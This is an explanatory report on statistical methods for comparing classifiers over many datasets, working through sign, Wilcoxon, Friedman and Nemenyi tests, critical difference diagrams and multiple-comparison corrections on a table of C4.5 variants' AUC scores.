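# Comparing classifiers across many datasets: the Nemenyi critical difference diagram and Bayesian analysis with a region of practical equivalence

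## The question and the table of scores

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples and assigns new cases to classes, such as "benign" or "malignant". Researchers who want to know which of several classifiers works best usually run all of them on a collection of datasets and record one performance score for each combination, which produces a score table of k classifiers by N datasets. Most often the score is accuracy (the share of test cases that the classifier labels correctly) or AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC equals the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

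These tables have grown. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of models for data in rows and columns, covers 11 models on 142 datasets, whereas comparisons in the early 2000s usually had well under 30 datasets. The standard reference on how to analyse such tables is *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006). Janez Demšar went through five years of proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning and found that between a quarter and a half of the papers comparing classifiers applied any statistical procedure to the overall comparison. He recommended tests based on ranks and introduced the critical difference diagram to show the results. Ten years later he co-wrote *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016), which argued for abandoning significance tests and instead computing the probability that one classifier is better than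 another.

For any pair of classifiers, the table can support one of three conclusions: one classifier is better by a margin large enough to matter, the two perform practically the same, or the data are inconclusive. A significance test can report "no significant difference" in both of the last two cases, so that result doesn't distinguish them. Suppose A and B have the same mean score over 14 datasets. If their scores never differ by more than 0.002, we can choose the one that takes less compute. If A leads by 0.10 on seven datasets and trails by 0.10 on the other seven, the mean difference is still zero, but the choice changes the score by 0.10 on every dataset.

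Current benchmarks regularly leave it unclear whether methods perform equally well or the tests failed to detect a difference. *TabBioMed* (2026), which covers 94 biomedical datasets, reports substantial overlap among its leading methods in pairwise tests, which is consistent with either explanation. *TabOmics* (2026), a paper on a model for molecular data, warns that its own tests cannot establish equivalence.

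### Four variants of C4.5

This report's running example is a table from Demšar's paper. The table concerns C4.5, Ross Quinlan's program for learning decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about a case's features, and each branch ends in a leaf, which gives a predicted class. Two settings limit the size of the tree. The setting m is the minimum number of training examples in a leaf, and cf is a confidence parameter that controls how heavily C4.5 prunes branches.

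Plain C4.5 in this table fixes m at 0 and cf at 0.25. C4.5+m tunes m over nine values between 0 and 50, C4.5+cf tunes cf over four values between 0 and 0.5, and C4.5+m+cf tries all the combinations. Each variant is tuned by cross-validation using only the training data. The scores are AUCs on 14 datasets from the public UCI repository.

| Dataset | C4.5 (untuned) | C4.5+m | C4.5+cf | C4.5+m+cf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
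| adult (a sample) | 0.763 | 0.768 | 0.771 | 0.798 |
| breast cancer | 0.599 | 0.591 | 0.590 | 0.569 |
| breast cancer wisconsin | 0.954 | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.967 |
| cmc | 0.628 | 0.661 | 0.654 | 0.657 |
| ionosphere | 0.882 | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.898 |
| iris | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.916 | 0.931 |
| liver disorders | 0.661 | 0.668 | 0.609 | 0.685 |
| lung cancer | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.563 | 0.625 |
| lymphography | 0.775 | 0.838 | 0.866 | 0.875 |
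| mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| primary tumor | 0.940 | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.962 |
| rheum | 0.619 | 0.666 | 0.614 | 0.669 |
| voting | 0.972 | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| wine | 0.957 | 0.978 | 0.946 | 0.970 |

C4.5+m+cf has the highest AUC on six datasets, C4.5+m on four, plain C4.5 on two and C4.5+cf on one. All four tie at 1.000 on mushroom. Tuning does not always help. On breast cancer, plain C4.5 scores highest and C4.5+m+cf, the most heavily tuned version, scores lowest, presumably because the settings that did best on the training data did not do best on the test data.

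### The dataset as the unit of sampling

The table has 14 observations per classifier, however many test cases lie behind each cell. Demšar states explicitly that "sample size" here means the number of datasets. Datasets are the unit because researchers want to make claims about how the classifiers perform on datasets of this kind, including ones that nobody has tried yet. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tables that contain text, formalizes this by treating the benchmark as N independent draws from an unknown distribution of datasets, over which each model has an expected performance. Real collections of datasets may not resemble independent draws.

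*Towards evidence-based computational statistics* (Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier, 2017) compares testing methods on many datasets to a clinical trial in which the datasets are the patients and the methods are the treatments. Every patient receives every treatment, so the observations are paired. Repeated runs on one dataset are like repeated blood pressure readings from one patient, in that they make the result for that dataset more accurate but don't increase the number of datasets.

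In ten-fold cross-validation, a researcher splits a dataset into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and rotates until each part has been the test set. The ten resulting scores are not independent, because any two of the training sets share eight parts. An ordinary t-test assumes independence, so it gives false positives far too often. The problem has no clean fix, because Nadeau and Bengio proved in 2003 (as Benavoli and colleagues recount) that no unbiased estimator exists for the correlation between folds.

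Demšar's approach avoids the problem by using resampling only to get a good estimate for each cell and basing the test on the variation between datasets. Pooling the five folds behind each C4.5 score into 70 "observations" would reintroduce the problem.

He requires each score to be a reliable estimate, which means running enough experiments on each dataset, and prefers that all the classifiers go through the same random splits, so that an unlucky split affects them all alike. He assumes nothing else about how the researcher sampled the training and test data. The number of experiments needed depends on the dataset. For most of its data, *Beyond IID* repeats three-fold cross-validation 20 times when there are fewer than 500 training cases, 10 times up to 2,500, and three times up to 250,000. Two of its models could not run on the largest datasets, and the benchmark fills those cells with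 the score of a default random forest (an ensemble of decision trees), which looks like any other score in the table.

The same rule holds in current work with language models. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models beat guessing on 24 established datasets. It averaged up to five runs per dataset and ran its tests on those averages, one per dataset.

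Following this rule can require many datasets. Boulesteix and colleagues calculate that detecting a 3-percentage-point difference in error rate with 80% power (defined below) takes 43 datasets if the differences have a standard deviation of 7 points across datasets. They consider that much variation common in their field, the classification of gene-expression data. Most of the comparisons they reviewed there used between 2 and 11 datasets.

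### From the null hypothesis to the posterior

A null hypothesis is the claim of no effect that a researcher tests, here that two classifiers perform equally well. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of results at least as extreme as those observed. If p is below a threshold α chosen beforehand, usually 0.05, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and calls the difference significant. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and a well-calibrated test makes this error at the rate α. Power is the probability that a test rejects a false null hypothesis.

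Family-wise error is the probability of at least one Type I error among all the tests in a study. It grows quickly with the number of classifiers, since four classifiers make six pairs and seven make 21. If the 21 tests were independent, each at α = 0.05, and no classifier really differed from another, the chance of at least one false claim would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%. Tests on one score table share columns, so they aren't independent and that figure is only a rough guide, but a correction is clearly needed.

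None of this gives the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The p-value also depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, with a refinement called AODE on the hepatitis dataset, where the mean gap in accuracy is only about 0.2 percentage points. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 of their 100 cross-validation results, but 0.048 with all 100, which is significant at the 0.05 level.

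Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantity before the data are observed. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each candidate value by the probability of the data under that value, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. The result is the posterior, which gives the probability that classifier A is better than classifier B, or better by more than 0.01.

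### The sign test

The paired difference between C4.5 and C4.5+m on a dataset is the AUC of C4.5+m minus the AUC of C4.5. The table below lists the 14 paired differences in order of size, with their ranks for the Wilcoxon test.

| Dataset | Paired difference | Rank of its size |
|---|---|---|
| lung cancer | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| mushroom | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| adult (a sample) | +0.005 | 3.5 |
| iris | −0.005 | 3.5 |
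| ionosphere | +0.006 | 5 |
| liver disorders | +0.007 | 6 |
| breast cancer | −0.008 | 7 |
| voting | +0.009 | 8 |
| breast cancer wisconsin | +0.017 | 9 |
| wine | +0.021 | 10 |
| primary tumor | +0.022 | 11 |
| cmc | +0.033 | 12 |
| rheum | +0.047 | 13 |
| lymphography | +0.063 | 14 |

C4.5+m has 10 wins, 2 losses and 2 ties, and the sign test uses only these counts. If the two variants were equally good, each dataset would be like a fair coin toss between them, and the number of wins would follow a binomial distribution.

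Demšar argues that ties support the null hypothesis, so he splits the two tied datasets evenly between the classifiers, which makes 11 wins out of 14. His table of critical values requires 11, so he calls the difference significant at the 5% level. A normal approximation gives the same threshold, 7 + 1.96 × √14/2 = 10.67, rounded up. The exact binomial test is a little stricter. In the table that accompanies McGill University's *The sign test*, three losses in 14 have a one-tailed probability of 0.029, so the two-tailed probability is 0.057, just above 5%. The McGill notes follow the more usual convention of dropping ties, which leaves 10 wins and 2 losses and gives a two-tailed p of about 0.039. Under the exact test, the difference is therefore significant if the ties are dropped but not if they are split, so anyone who reports a sign test on so few datasets should state which convention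 they used.

The same counts also give a posterior for θ, the probability that C4.5+m wins on a dataset where the two variants do not tie. With a uniform prior on θ from 0 to 1, the posterior after 10 wins and 2 losses is proportional to θ¹⁰(1 − θ)². Under this posterior, the probability that C4.5+m wins more often than it loses (θ > 1/2) is 0.989. The p-value of 0.039 is instead the probability of a split at least this uneven if both variants were equally likely to win.

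The sign test ignores the size of the differences, so it doesn't need to assume that a gain of 0.01 on one dataset is comparable to a gain of 0.01 on another. It assumes only that the datasets are independent. Some researchers count only the wins that are significant on the individual dataset, because the others may be luck. Demšar replies with a thought experiment in which algorithm A beats algorithm B on every one of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly. Any one of those wins might be luck, but all 1,000 could not be. The sign test has low power, since it rejects the null hypothesis only when one classifier wins on nearly every dataset.

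### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test keeps some information about the size of the paired differences. It ranks them by absolute value, smallest first, and gives tied values the average of their ranks. It then sums the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. Demšar splits the ranks of zero differences evenly between the two sums.

The wins contribute 91.5 and one of the two zeros adds 1.5, which makes 93. The losses on iris and breast cancer contribute 3.5 and 7, and the other zero brings their sum to 12. If the two variants were equally good, each sum would be near 52.5, half of the total of 105. The critical value for 14 datasets at the 5% level is 21. The smaller sum is well below it, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the variants are equally good. Without the two zeros, the sums are 71.5 and 6.5, and the critical value for 12 datasets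 is 14 (Sarty, 2020, *Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Test Critical Values Table*). The test therefore rejects under either treatment of ties, whereas the result of the sign test depends on the treatment.

For more than about 25 datasets a normal approximation replaces the table. With T the smaller rank sum,

z = (T − N(N+1)/4) / √(N(N+1)(2N+1)/24),

and the test rejects at the 5% level when z is below −1.96. For the C4.5 pair z comes to −2.54.

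The Wilcoxon test rejects the null hypothesis because both of C4.5+m's losses are small. If its wins on lymphography and rheum had been losses of the same size, and its losses on iris and breast cancer had been wins of the same size, it would still have had 10 wins and 2 losses, and the sign test would have given the same result. But the smaller rank sum would have been 28.5, and the Wilcoxon test would not have rejected.

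Using sizes in this way assumes that differences are comparable across datasets, at least in their order. The gain of 0.047 on rheum outranks the gain of 0.009 on voting. But the voting gain closes about a third of the distance from the plain program's 0.972 to a perfect score, while the rheum gain closes about an eighth, so ranking by the share of remaining error removed would reverse their order. The paired t-test relies on a stronger assumption, because it averages the raw differences. Lymphography and rheum supply half of the total gain of 0.217 that C4.5+m makes over the 14 datasets, so they would largely decide the average, whereas ranking limits their influence.

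Heavy rounding creates ties. At two decimals, the six smallest non-zero differences in the table, from 0.005 to 0.009, would all become 0.01 and share a rank. The conclusion about this pair would not change, but in closer cases such ties reduce the test's power.

The test also assumes that the paired differences come from a symmetric distribution, and Benavoli and colleagues note that it is miscalibrated when the distribution is asymmetric. Researchers seldom check for symmetry, and a check on 14 datasets would have little power. The C4.5 differences look asymmetric, with gains of up to 0.063 and no loss larger than 0.008. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, base the choice between the two tests on whether symmetry is plausible for the data.

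Demšar also compared the tests by experiment, running each one on the accuracies of real classifiers over 1,000 random selections of ten datasets from a pool of forty. The Wilcoxon test rejected more often than the t-test in almost every case, and the sign test was by far the weakest. He could not tell how many of the rejections were correct, because nobody knows the true differences between real classifiers. He took the t-test's lower rejection rate as a sign that real score tables violate its assumptions, since it would otherwise be more powerful than the Wilcoxon test.

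The Wilcoxon result for C4.5 supports the claim that tuning m tends to raise the AUC, but it is much less informative about the size of the gain. The median paired difference is 0.008, and the two variants are within 0.01 of each other on eight of the 14 datasets. A researcher who considers an AUC difference of 0.01 negligible could accept the rejection of the null hypothesis and still see no practical reason to prefer C4.5+m on most of these datasets.

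## Average ranks, the Friedman test and the Nemenyi critical difference

The sign test and the Wilcoxon test compare two classifiers. To compare more, Demšar recommends first using the Friedman test to check whether the classifiers' average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. If they do, a follow-up test identifies which pairs differ. His default for comparing all pairs is the Nemenyi test, which compares each gap in average rank with a single threshold, the critical difference (CD).

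### Ranks within each dataset

On each dataset the classifier with the best score gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. Tied classifiers each get the average of the ranks they span, as in the Wilcoxon test. The four C4.5 variants tie for first on mushroom, so each gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5.

| Dataset | C4.5 | C4.5+m | C4.5+cf | C4.5+m+cf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (a sample) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
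| breast cancer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| breast cancer wisconsin | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| cmc | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| ionosphere | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| iris | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| liver disorders | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| lung cancer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| lymphography | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| mushroom | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| primary tumor | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| rheum | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| voting | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| wine | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
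| **Average rank** | **3.143** | **2.000** | **2.893** | **1.964** |

Ranks should come from unrounded scores. In the voting row, C4.5+cf and C4.5+m+cf both have an AUC of 0.975, but Demšar ranks them 2 and 3, presumably because they differ in a later decimal. Ranking the rounded scores instead gives average ranks of 2.929 and 1.929, though the conclusions below stay the same.

C4.5+m+cf has the best average rank, but it leads C4.5+m by only 0.036, which is half a rank on one of the 14 datasets.

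### The Friedman test

The null hypothesis is that all the classifiers perform equally well, so that on each dataset every ordering of them is equally likely. Each average rank should then be close to (k + 1)/2, which is 2.5 for four classifiers. With R_j the average rank of classifier j, the Friedman statistic is

χ²_F = [12N / (k(k+1))] × [Σ R_j² − k(k+1)²/4].

The second bracket equals the sum of the squared distances of the average ranks from (k + 1)/2. The factor in front scales this sum to have a mean of k − 1 when the null hypothesis is true. In large tables, the statistic then approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of k − 1 squared independent standard normal variables.

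For the C4.5 table, the squared distances are 0.413, 0.250, 0.154 and 0.287, which sum to 1.105. The factor is 12 × 14/20 = 8.4, so the statistic is 9.28. The statistic would average 3 if the variants were equally good. The 5% critical value is 7.81, so the test rejects the null hypothesis.

Demšar's rule of thumb is that the chi-squared approximation needs more than 10 datasets and more than 5 classifiers. Statistics textbooks give exact critical values for smaller tables. Iman and Davenport showed in 1980 that the approximation is too conservative, meaning that it rejects less often than it should, and proposed a corrected statistic:

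F_F = (N − 1)χ²_F / [N(k − 1) − χ²_F].

χ²_F is at most N(k − 1), which it reaches when the classifiers rank in the same order on every dataset. The denominator of F_F is therefore the difference between this maximum and the observed χ²_F. F_F follows an F distribution with k − 1 and (k − 1)(N − 1) degrees of freedom, here 3 and 39, which gives a critical value of 2.85. Since F_F = 13 × 9.28/(42 − 9.28) = 3.69, the corrected test also rejects the null hypothesis.

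Neither formula accounts for ties, which reduce the possible spread of the ranks. The usual correction divides χ²_F by a factor that depends on the number and size of the ties. For this table the factor is 0.907, so software that applies the correction will report a χ²_F of 10.23 instead of Demšar's 9.28. The correction also raises F_F to 4.19.

### The critical difference

The Nemenyi test calls two classifiers significantly different if their average ranks differ by at least

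CD = q × √(k(k+1) / (6N)).

The square root in the critical difference formula is the standard deviation of the difference between two average ranks when all the classifiers are equally good. In that case, each rank on a single dataset has a variance of (k² − 1)/12. The ranks have a fixed sum, so they are negatively correlated, and any two have a covariance of −(k + 1)/12. The variance of their difference is therefore 2(k² − 1)/12 + 2(k + 1)/12 = k(k + 1)/6. Averaging over N independent datasets divides this variance by N. For the C4.5 table, the square root is 0.488.

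The multiplier q accounts for testing all the pairs at once. For one pair chosen in advance, it would be 1.96. The largest gap is between the best and worst average ranks, so if this gap rarely exceeds a threshold by chance, the other gaps rarely do either. The Studentized range distribution describes the gap between the largest and smallest of k independent normal variables, measured in standard deviations of a single variable. For four variables, the gap exceeds 3.633 in 5% of cases. The square root in the formula is the standard deviation of a difference between two average ranks, which is √2 times as large as the standard deviation that this distribution uses, so q = 3.633/√2 = 2.569. Eisinga, Heskes, Pelzer and colleagues (2017), in *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums*, explain that the distribution applies because, under the null hypothesis, differences between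 rank sums have the same covariances as differences between independent variables.

Some descriptions leave out the division by √2. Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, define q as the Studentized range statistic itself. A researcher who put 3.633 from a standard table into the formula would get a CD of 1.77 for the C4.5 table instead of 1.25.

The table gives Demšar's values of q and the resulting CD at the 5% level for 14 and 54 datasets.

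| Classifiers (k) | q at 5% | q at 10% | CD, N = 14 | CD, N = 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.960 | 1.645 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 2.343 | 2.052 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2.569 | 2.291 | 1.25 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 2.728 | 2.459 | 1.63 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 2.850 | 2.589 | 2.02 | 1.03 |
| 7 | 2.949 | 2.693 | 2.41 | 1.23 |
| 8 | 3.031 | 2.780 | 2.81 | 1.43 |
| 9 | 3.102 | 2.855 | 3.21 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 3.164 | 2.920 | 3.62 | 1.84 |

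For the C4.5 variants, the CD at the 5% level is 2.569 × 0.488 = 1.25. The largest gap in average rank, between plain C4.5 and C4.5+m+cf, is 1.179, so no difference is significant. At the 10% level the CD is 1.12, and plain C4.5 is significantly worse than both C4.5+m (a gap of 1.143) and C4.5+m+cf. C4.5+cf does not differ significantly from any other variant.

At the 5% level, the Friedman test detects a difference among the four variants, but the Nemenyi test finds no significant difference between any pair. This can happen because the Friedman statistic is based on the sum of the squared distances of all four average ranks from 2.5, while the Nemenyi test compares one pair at a time. Here, two variants are well above 2.5 and two are well below. If C4.5 and C4.5+m+cf were still 1.179 apart, evenly spaced around 2.5, but the other two variants both had an average rank of 2.5, the Friedman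 statistic would be only 5.8, which is not significant. Demšar saw a significant Friedman test with no significant pair in only a few of a thousand experiments. In that situation, he writes, a researcher can conclude only that some of the algorithms differ.

Conversely, the Friedman test may not reject even when the average ranks of two variants differ by more than the CD. This would happen if two variants had average ranks of 2.5 and the other two were 1.26 apart. Under the two-step procedure, the researcher would then skip the Nemenyi test and claim no differences.

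The CD grows with the number of classifiers. On 54 datasets, it is 0.64 for four classifiers and 1.84 for ten. Much of that growth reflects the wider range between the best and worst possible rank, since both values are about a fifth of that range. But if no other classifier ever ranks between two given classifiers, their average ranks can differ by at most 1, however many classifiers are compared. With ten classifiers on 54 datasets, the test could not separate such a pair even if one beat the other on every dataset. The CD is inversely proportional to √N, so halving it takes four times as many datasets.

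Recent papers show how large the CD can get. *MDL-GBG* (2026) compares eight clustering methods, which group cases without labels, on 18 datasets, giving a CD of 2.47. Its best variant has the lowest average rank on all three quality measures, but on normalized mutual information it differs significantly from only three of the seven other methods. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compares seven ways of generating explanations on six datasets. The CD is 3.68, while the largest possible gap between average ranks is 6. Some pairs still differ significantly, mostly template-based methods from methods that use language models.

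### Reading the diagram

A CD diagram for the C4.5 variants has a horizontal axis showing average ranks from 4 on the left to 1 on the right. Demšar puts the best ranks on the right, though many later diagrams reverse this. Plain C4.5 is at 3.14 and C4.5+cf at 2.89, while C4.5+m and C4.5+m+cf nearly coincide at 2.00 and 1.96. A short line above the axis shows the length of the CD. Thick bars below the axis join each group of classifiers in which no two are significantly different.

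At the 5% level, a single bar joins all four variants. At the 10% level there are two bars, one from C4.5 to C4.5+cf and one from C4.5+cf to C4.5+m+cf. Plain C4.5 shares no bar with C4.5+m or C4.5+m+cf, so it differs significantly from both.

The two bars overlap at C4.5+cf, and Demšar concludes that "the experimental data is not sufficient to reach any conclusion regarding C4.5+cf". Its true performance may match that of plain C4.5, match that of the variants with a tuned m, or lie somewhere in between. Demšar calls it "statistical nonsense" to say that C4.5+cf belongs to both groups, because one classifier cannot come from two different populations.

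Bars can overlap in this way because non-significance is not transitive. A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A and C differ significantly. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 108 time-series datasets. One bar joins the top-ranked MultiROCKET to H-InceptionTime, and another joins H-InceptionTime to InceptionTime and ROCKET. MultiROCKET is therefore significantly better than InceptionTime and ROCKET, but the tests do not establish whether it is better than H-InceptionTime.

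A bar also doesn't show that the classifiers it joins are equally good. Demšar himself goes too far in his second example, which compares six ways of scoring features for keyword prediction on five groups of documents, when he writes that the three best "seem to have equivalent performances". With six methods and five datasets, the CD at the 5% level is 3.37 and the largest possible gap in average rank is 5, so the test would have missed all but very large differences.

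A method's position on the axis can also mislead. Henderson and Fulcher (2026), in *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks*, object that ranking statistically similar methods imposes a false hierarchy on them. They compared nine feature sets on 124 datasets with a method that accounts for the size of differences, and 85.3% of the pairwise comparisons were ties. A diagram of average ranks would still have ordered the nine sets from best to worst.

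The bars in many recent diagrams come from a test other than Nemenyi's. Henderson and Fulcher describe the usual practice in time-series classification, which is to order the classifiers by average rank but test each pair with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, correcting for the number of pairs with Holm's procedure (explained below). The *Manual* of one program for drawing CD diagrams describes the same approach, with Bonferroni's correction as an alternative. These pairwise tests have no single CD, so two classifiers that are close in average rank may differ significantly while two that are further apart do not, which cannot happen with the Nemenyi test. A caption should therefore name the test used to draw the bars.

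### Comparing against one control

The Nemenyi test corrects for all k(k − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. A researcher who only wants to know whether new methods improve on an existing one can treat the existing method as a control, which requires only k − 1 comparisons and allows a less demanding threshold.

The Bonferroni-Dunn test divides α by k − 1 and otherwise uses the same CD formula. For four classifiers, q falls from 2.569 to 2.394, and the CD for the C4.5 table falls from 1.25 to 1.17. If the hypothesis, set before the experiment, is that tuning improves plain C4.5, then plain C4.5 is the control. C4.5+m+cf is significantly better than the control, with an average rank difference of 1.179, while C4.5+m falls just short at 1.143 and C4.5+cf falls far short at 0.250. In the diagram, the researcher marks an interval of one CD on either side of the control, and every classifier outside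 it differs significantly from the control.

Holm's procedure is stronger and needs no additional assumptions. It converts each gap to a z-value by dividing it by the standard deviation of 0.488, and finds the p-value from the normal distribution. It then goes through the p-values from the smallest up, with a threshold that becomes more lenient at each step, and stops at the first failure:

| Compared with C4.5 | z | p | Holm's threshold | Result |
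|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5+m+cf | 2.416 | 0.016 | 0.05/3 = 0.017 | reject |
| C4.5+m | 2.342 | 0.019 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | reject |
| C4.5+cf | 0.512 | 0.607 | 0.05 | retain |

Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with the same threshold as the Bonferroni-Dunn test. After rejecting that hypothesis, it has two left, so the next threshold is 0.05/2, and it also rejects the hypothesis for C4.5+m. Demšar also describes Hochberg's procedure, which starts from the largest p-value, and Hommel's, which is more complicated. Both reject at least as often as Holm's, but they may sometimes exceed the intended family-wise error. On this table, they give the same result as Holm's.

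Comparing classifiers only with a control allows a smaller correction for multiple testing, but this is valid only if the researcher chooses the control before seeing the results. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, warn that repeating the analysis with different controls may fail to limit the family-wise error. Choosing the top-ranked classifier as the control after seeing the results raises a similar problem, because any of the classifiers could have ranked first.

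### Stronger tests for all pairs

García and Herrera advise against the Nemenyi test even for comparing all pairs, because it misses many obvious differences. Their example compares the accuracy of five classifiers on 30 datasets. The average ranks are 2.100 for C4.5, 2.200 for naive Bayes, 3.117 for CN2 (a program that learns rules), 3.250 for 1-NN (which copies the class of the most similar training case) and 4.333 for a kernel classifier. The Friedman test rejects the null hypothesis that all five perform equally, with F_F = 14.3 against a critical value of 2.45.

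They then apply four procedures to the ten pairs. The table shows adjusted p-values. Each is the lowest family-wise error rate at which the procedure would reject the null hypothesis for that pair. Bold type marks rejections at the 5% level.

| Pair | Nemenyi | Holm | Shaffer | Bergmann-Hommel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 and kernel | **<0.001** | **<0.001** | **<0.001** | **<0.001** |
| naive Bayes and kernel | **<0.001** | **<0.001** | **<0.001** | **<0.001** |
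| CN2 and kernel | **0.029** | **0.023** | **0.017** | **0.012** |
| C4.5 and 1-NN | **0.049** | **0.034** | **0.029** | **0.029** |
| 1-NN and kernel | 0.080 | **0.048** | **0.048** | **0.032** |
| naive Bayes and 1-NN | 0.101 | 0.051 | **0.048** | **0.032** |
| C4.5 and CN2 | 0.128 | 0.051 | 0.051 | **0.038** |
| naive Bayes and CN2 | 0.247 | 0.074 | 0.074 | **0.038** |
| 1-NN and CN2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
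| C4.5 and naive Bayes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Their version of the Nemenyi test divides α by the number of pairs, which is slightly stricter than using the Studentized range. For five classifiers, the multiplier is 2.807 instead of 2.728. Holm's procedure works as it does for comparisons with a control, but with five classifiers it starts at 0.05/10, then uses 0.05/9, and so on.

Shaffer's procedure also uses the logical links between the hypotheses. If two of the five classifiers differ, at most six of the other nine pairs can be equal, which happens when four classifiers are alike and the fifth differs from them. After the first rejection, Shaffer's threshold is therefore 0.05/6, whereas Holm's is 0.05/9. The Bergmann-Hommel procedure goes further and lists every set of equalities that could all be true together. It retains an equality only if it belongs to at least one such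 set whose smallest p-value exceeds α divided by the number of equalities in the set. There are 51 sets to check for five classifiers and 21,146 for nine, so the computation grows quickly with the number of classifiers.

In this example the extra power makes the result much easier to interpret, because the Bergmann-Hommel procedure separates the classifiers into three groups with no overlap: C4.5 and naive Bayes, then 1-NN and CN2, then the kernel classifier. When García and Herrera repeated the analysis on random selections of ten datasets from a pool of fifty, the four procedures had the same order of power, with Bergmann-Hommel rejecting most often and Nemenyi least. They recommend Holm's procedure when there are many datasets relative to classifiers, strongly encourage Shaffer's because it is hardly more difficult, and recommend Bergmann-Hommel only when the differences are small.

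None of these procedures would find a significant difference in the C4.5 table at the 5% level. With six pairs, they reject nothing unless the smallest p-value is at most 0.05/6 = 0.0083, and here it is 0.016. The Wilcoxon test did find a difference between C4.5 and C4.5+m, but it tested only that pair, with no correction for the other five.

### Exact p-values

The procedures above rely on approximations that hold when there are many datasets. Eisinga and colleagues instead count exactly how many of the (k!)^N possible sets of rankings give a difference in rank sums (average ranks multiplied by N) at least as large as the observed one. The researcher still has to correct the resulting p-values for the number of pairs.

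Eisinga and colleagues found that the normal approximation with a Bonferroni correction is too strict when there are more classifiers than datasets. For 25 classifiers on 5 datasets, it requires a rank-sum difference of 88, while the exact critical value is 83. When there are more datasets than classifiers, the Studentized range approximation used in the Nemenyi test sets the threshold too low, so the test rejects too easily.

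The choice between the normal approximation and the exact calculation can change the conclusions. When 11 methods for analysing laboratory measurements of gene activity were compared on four performance indicators, the approximation gave one significantly different pair and the exact calculation gave four. Every version of the test assumes that the indicators are independent, but the paper's reviewers pointed out that they may not be.

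The exact calculation can also handle some missing results. Another study dropped one of its ten datasets for all 12 methods because two of them had no score on it. The exact calculation can keep that dataset by ranking ten methods on it and 12 on the others.

### The case for ranks

The method's strongest advantage is that it doesn't need scores on a common scale. Like the sign test, it uses only the order of the classifiers within each dataset, so the same procedure works for accuracy, error ratios, model size or computing time. It also doesn't require normally distributed scores, unlike analysis of variance (ANOVA), the standard parametric test for several related groups. In Demšar's experiments on real classifiers, the Friedman test rejected the null hypothesis more often than ANOVA when the classifiers were similar, and about as often when they differed more.

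Ranks also resist outliers. C4.5+m+cf has an AUC of 0.569 on the breast cancer dataset, the lowest of the four classifiers. If it had scored 0.300, its lead in mean AUC over plain C4.5 would have shrunk from 0.022 to 0.003, but its average rank would still be 1.964.

Average ranks give a severe failure no more weight than a narrow loss. Rajabinasab and colleagues construct a case in which method A scores 0.95 against B's 0.50 on 20 datasets and 0.94 against B's 0.95 on another 20. A third method always comes last, so A and B have the same average rank of 1.5. They accept, though, that performance gaps are not necessarily comparable across datasets, which is the main reason for using ranks.

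The Nemenyi test also limits the family-wise error. If no classifier differs from any other, the probability of any false claim of a difference is about 5%, however many pairs are compared. The guarantee covers only this case. Oude Voshaar (1980), in *(k − 1)-Mean Significance Levels of Nonparametric Multiple Comparisons Procedures*, showed that when one classifier differs from the rest, the probability of a false claim among the others can exceed α. When real differences exist, the standard deviation in the CD formula is usually too large, according to Eisinga and colleagues, so the test misses some of them. The other classifiers in the pool can also change the result for a pair by changing the gap between its average ranks.

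A critical difference (CD) diagram shows the order of the classifiers, the gaps between their average ranks and the outcome of every pairwise test in one small figure, even when the score table has thousands of cells. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues, who propose a replacement for the diagram, count this simplicity as a major strength and report that it is now ubiquitous in time-series classification.

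## How the other classifiers change the verdict on a pair

The Nemenyi test compares two classifiers by their average ranks, so its verdict on the pair also depends on the rest of the pool. If A beats B on a dataset, their ranks there differ by 1 plus the number of other classifiers that score between them. Across all N datasets, A's lead in average rank is

lead = (W_A − W_B)/N + Σ_C (AB_C − BA_C)/N.

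W_A and W_B are the wins of A and B against each other. The sum is over the other classifiers C. AB_C is the number of datasets on which C scores between A and B with A ahead, and BA_C is the number with B ahead. Ties count as half.

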